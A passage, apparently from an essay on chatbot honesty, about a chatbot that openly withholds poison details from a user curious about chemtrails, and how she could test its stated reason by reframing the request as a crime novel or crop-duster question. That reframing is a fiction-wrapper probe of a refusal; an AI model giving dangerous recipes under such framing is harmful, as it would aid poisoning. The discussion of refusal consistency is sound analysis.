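The openly partial answer addresses the part of her question that bears on the theory. Any poison would thin out on the way down, which counts against chemtrails. The reason for withholding the rest would apply whether or not the plot were real, so the omission isn't evidence for it. A determined believer could still object that the chatbot has admitted that suitable chemicals exist, but everyone already knows that poisons exist.

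She can also check the stated reason by asking for the same details for a crime novel, or about a crop-duster instead of an airliner. The chatbot should stop at the same point each time. If it does, she has some evidence that the rule is about poison rather than chemtrails. If it gives her the recipe for the novel, the stated reason was false and the chatbot has also helped with something dangerous.
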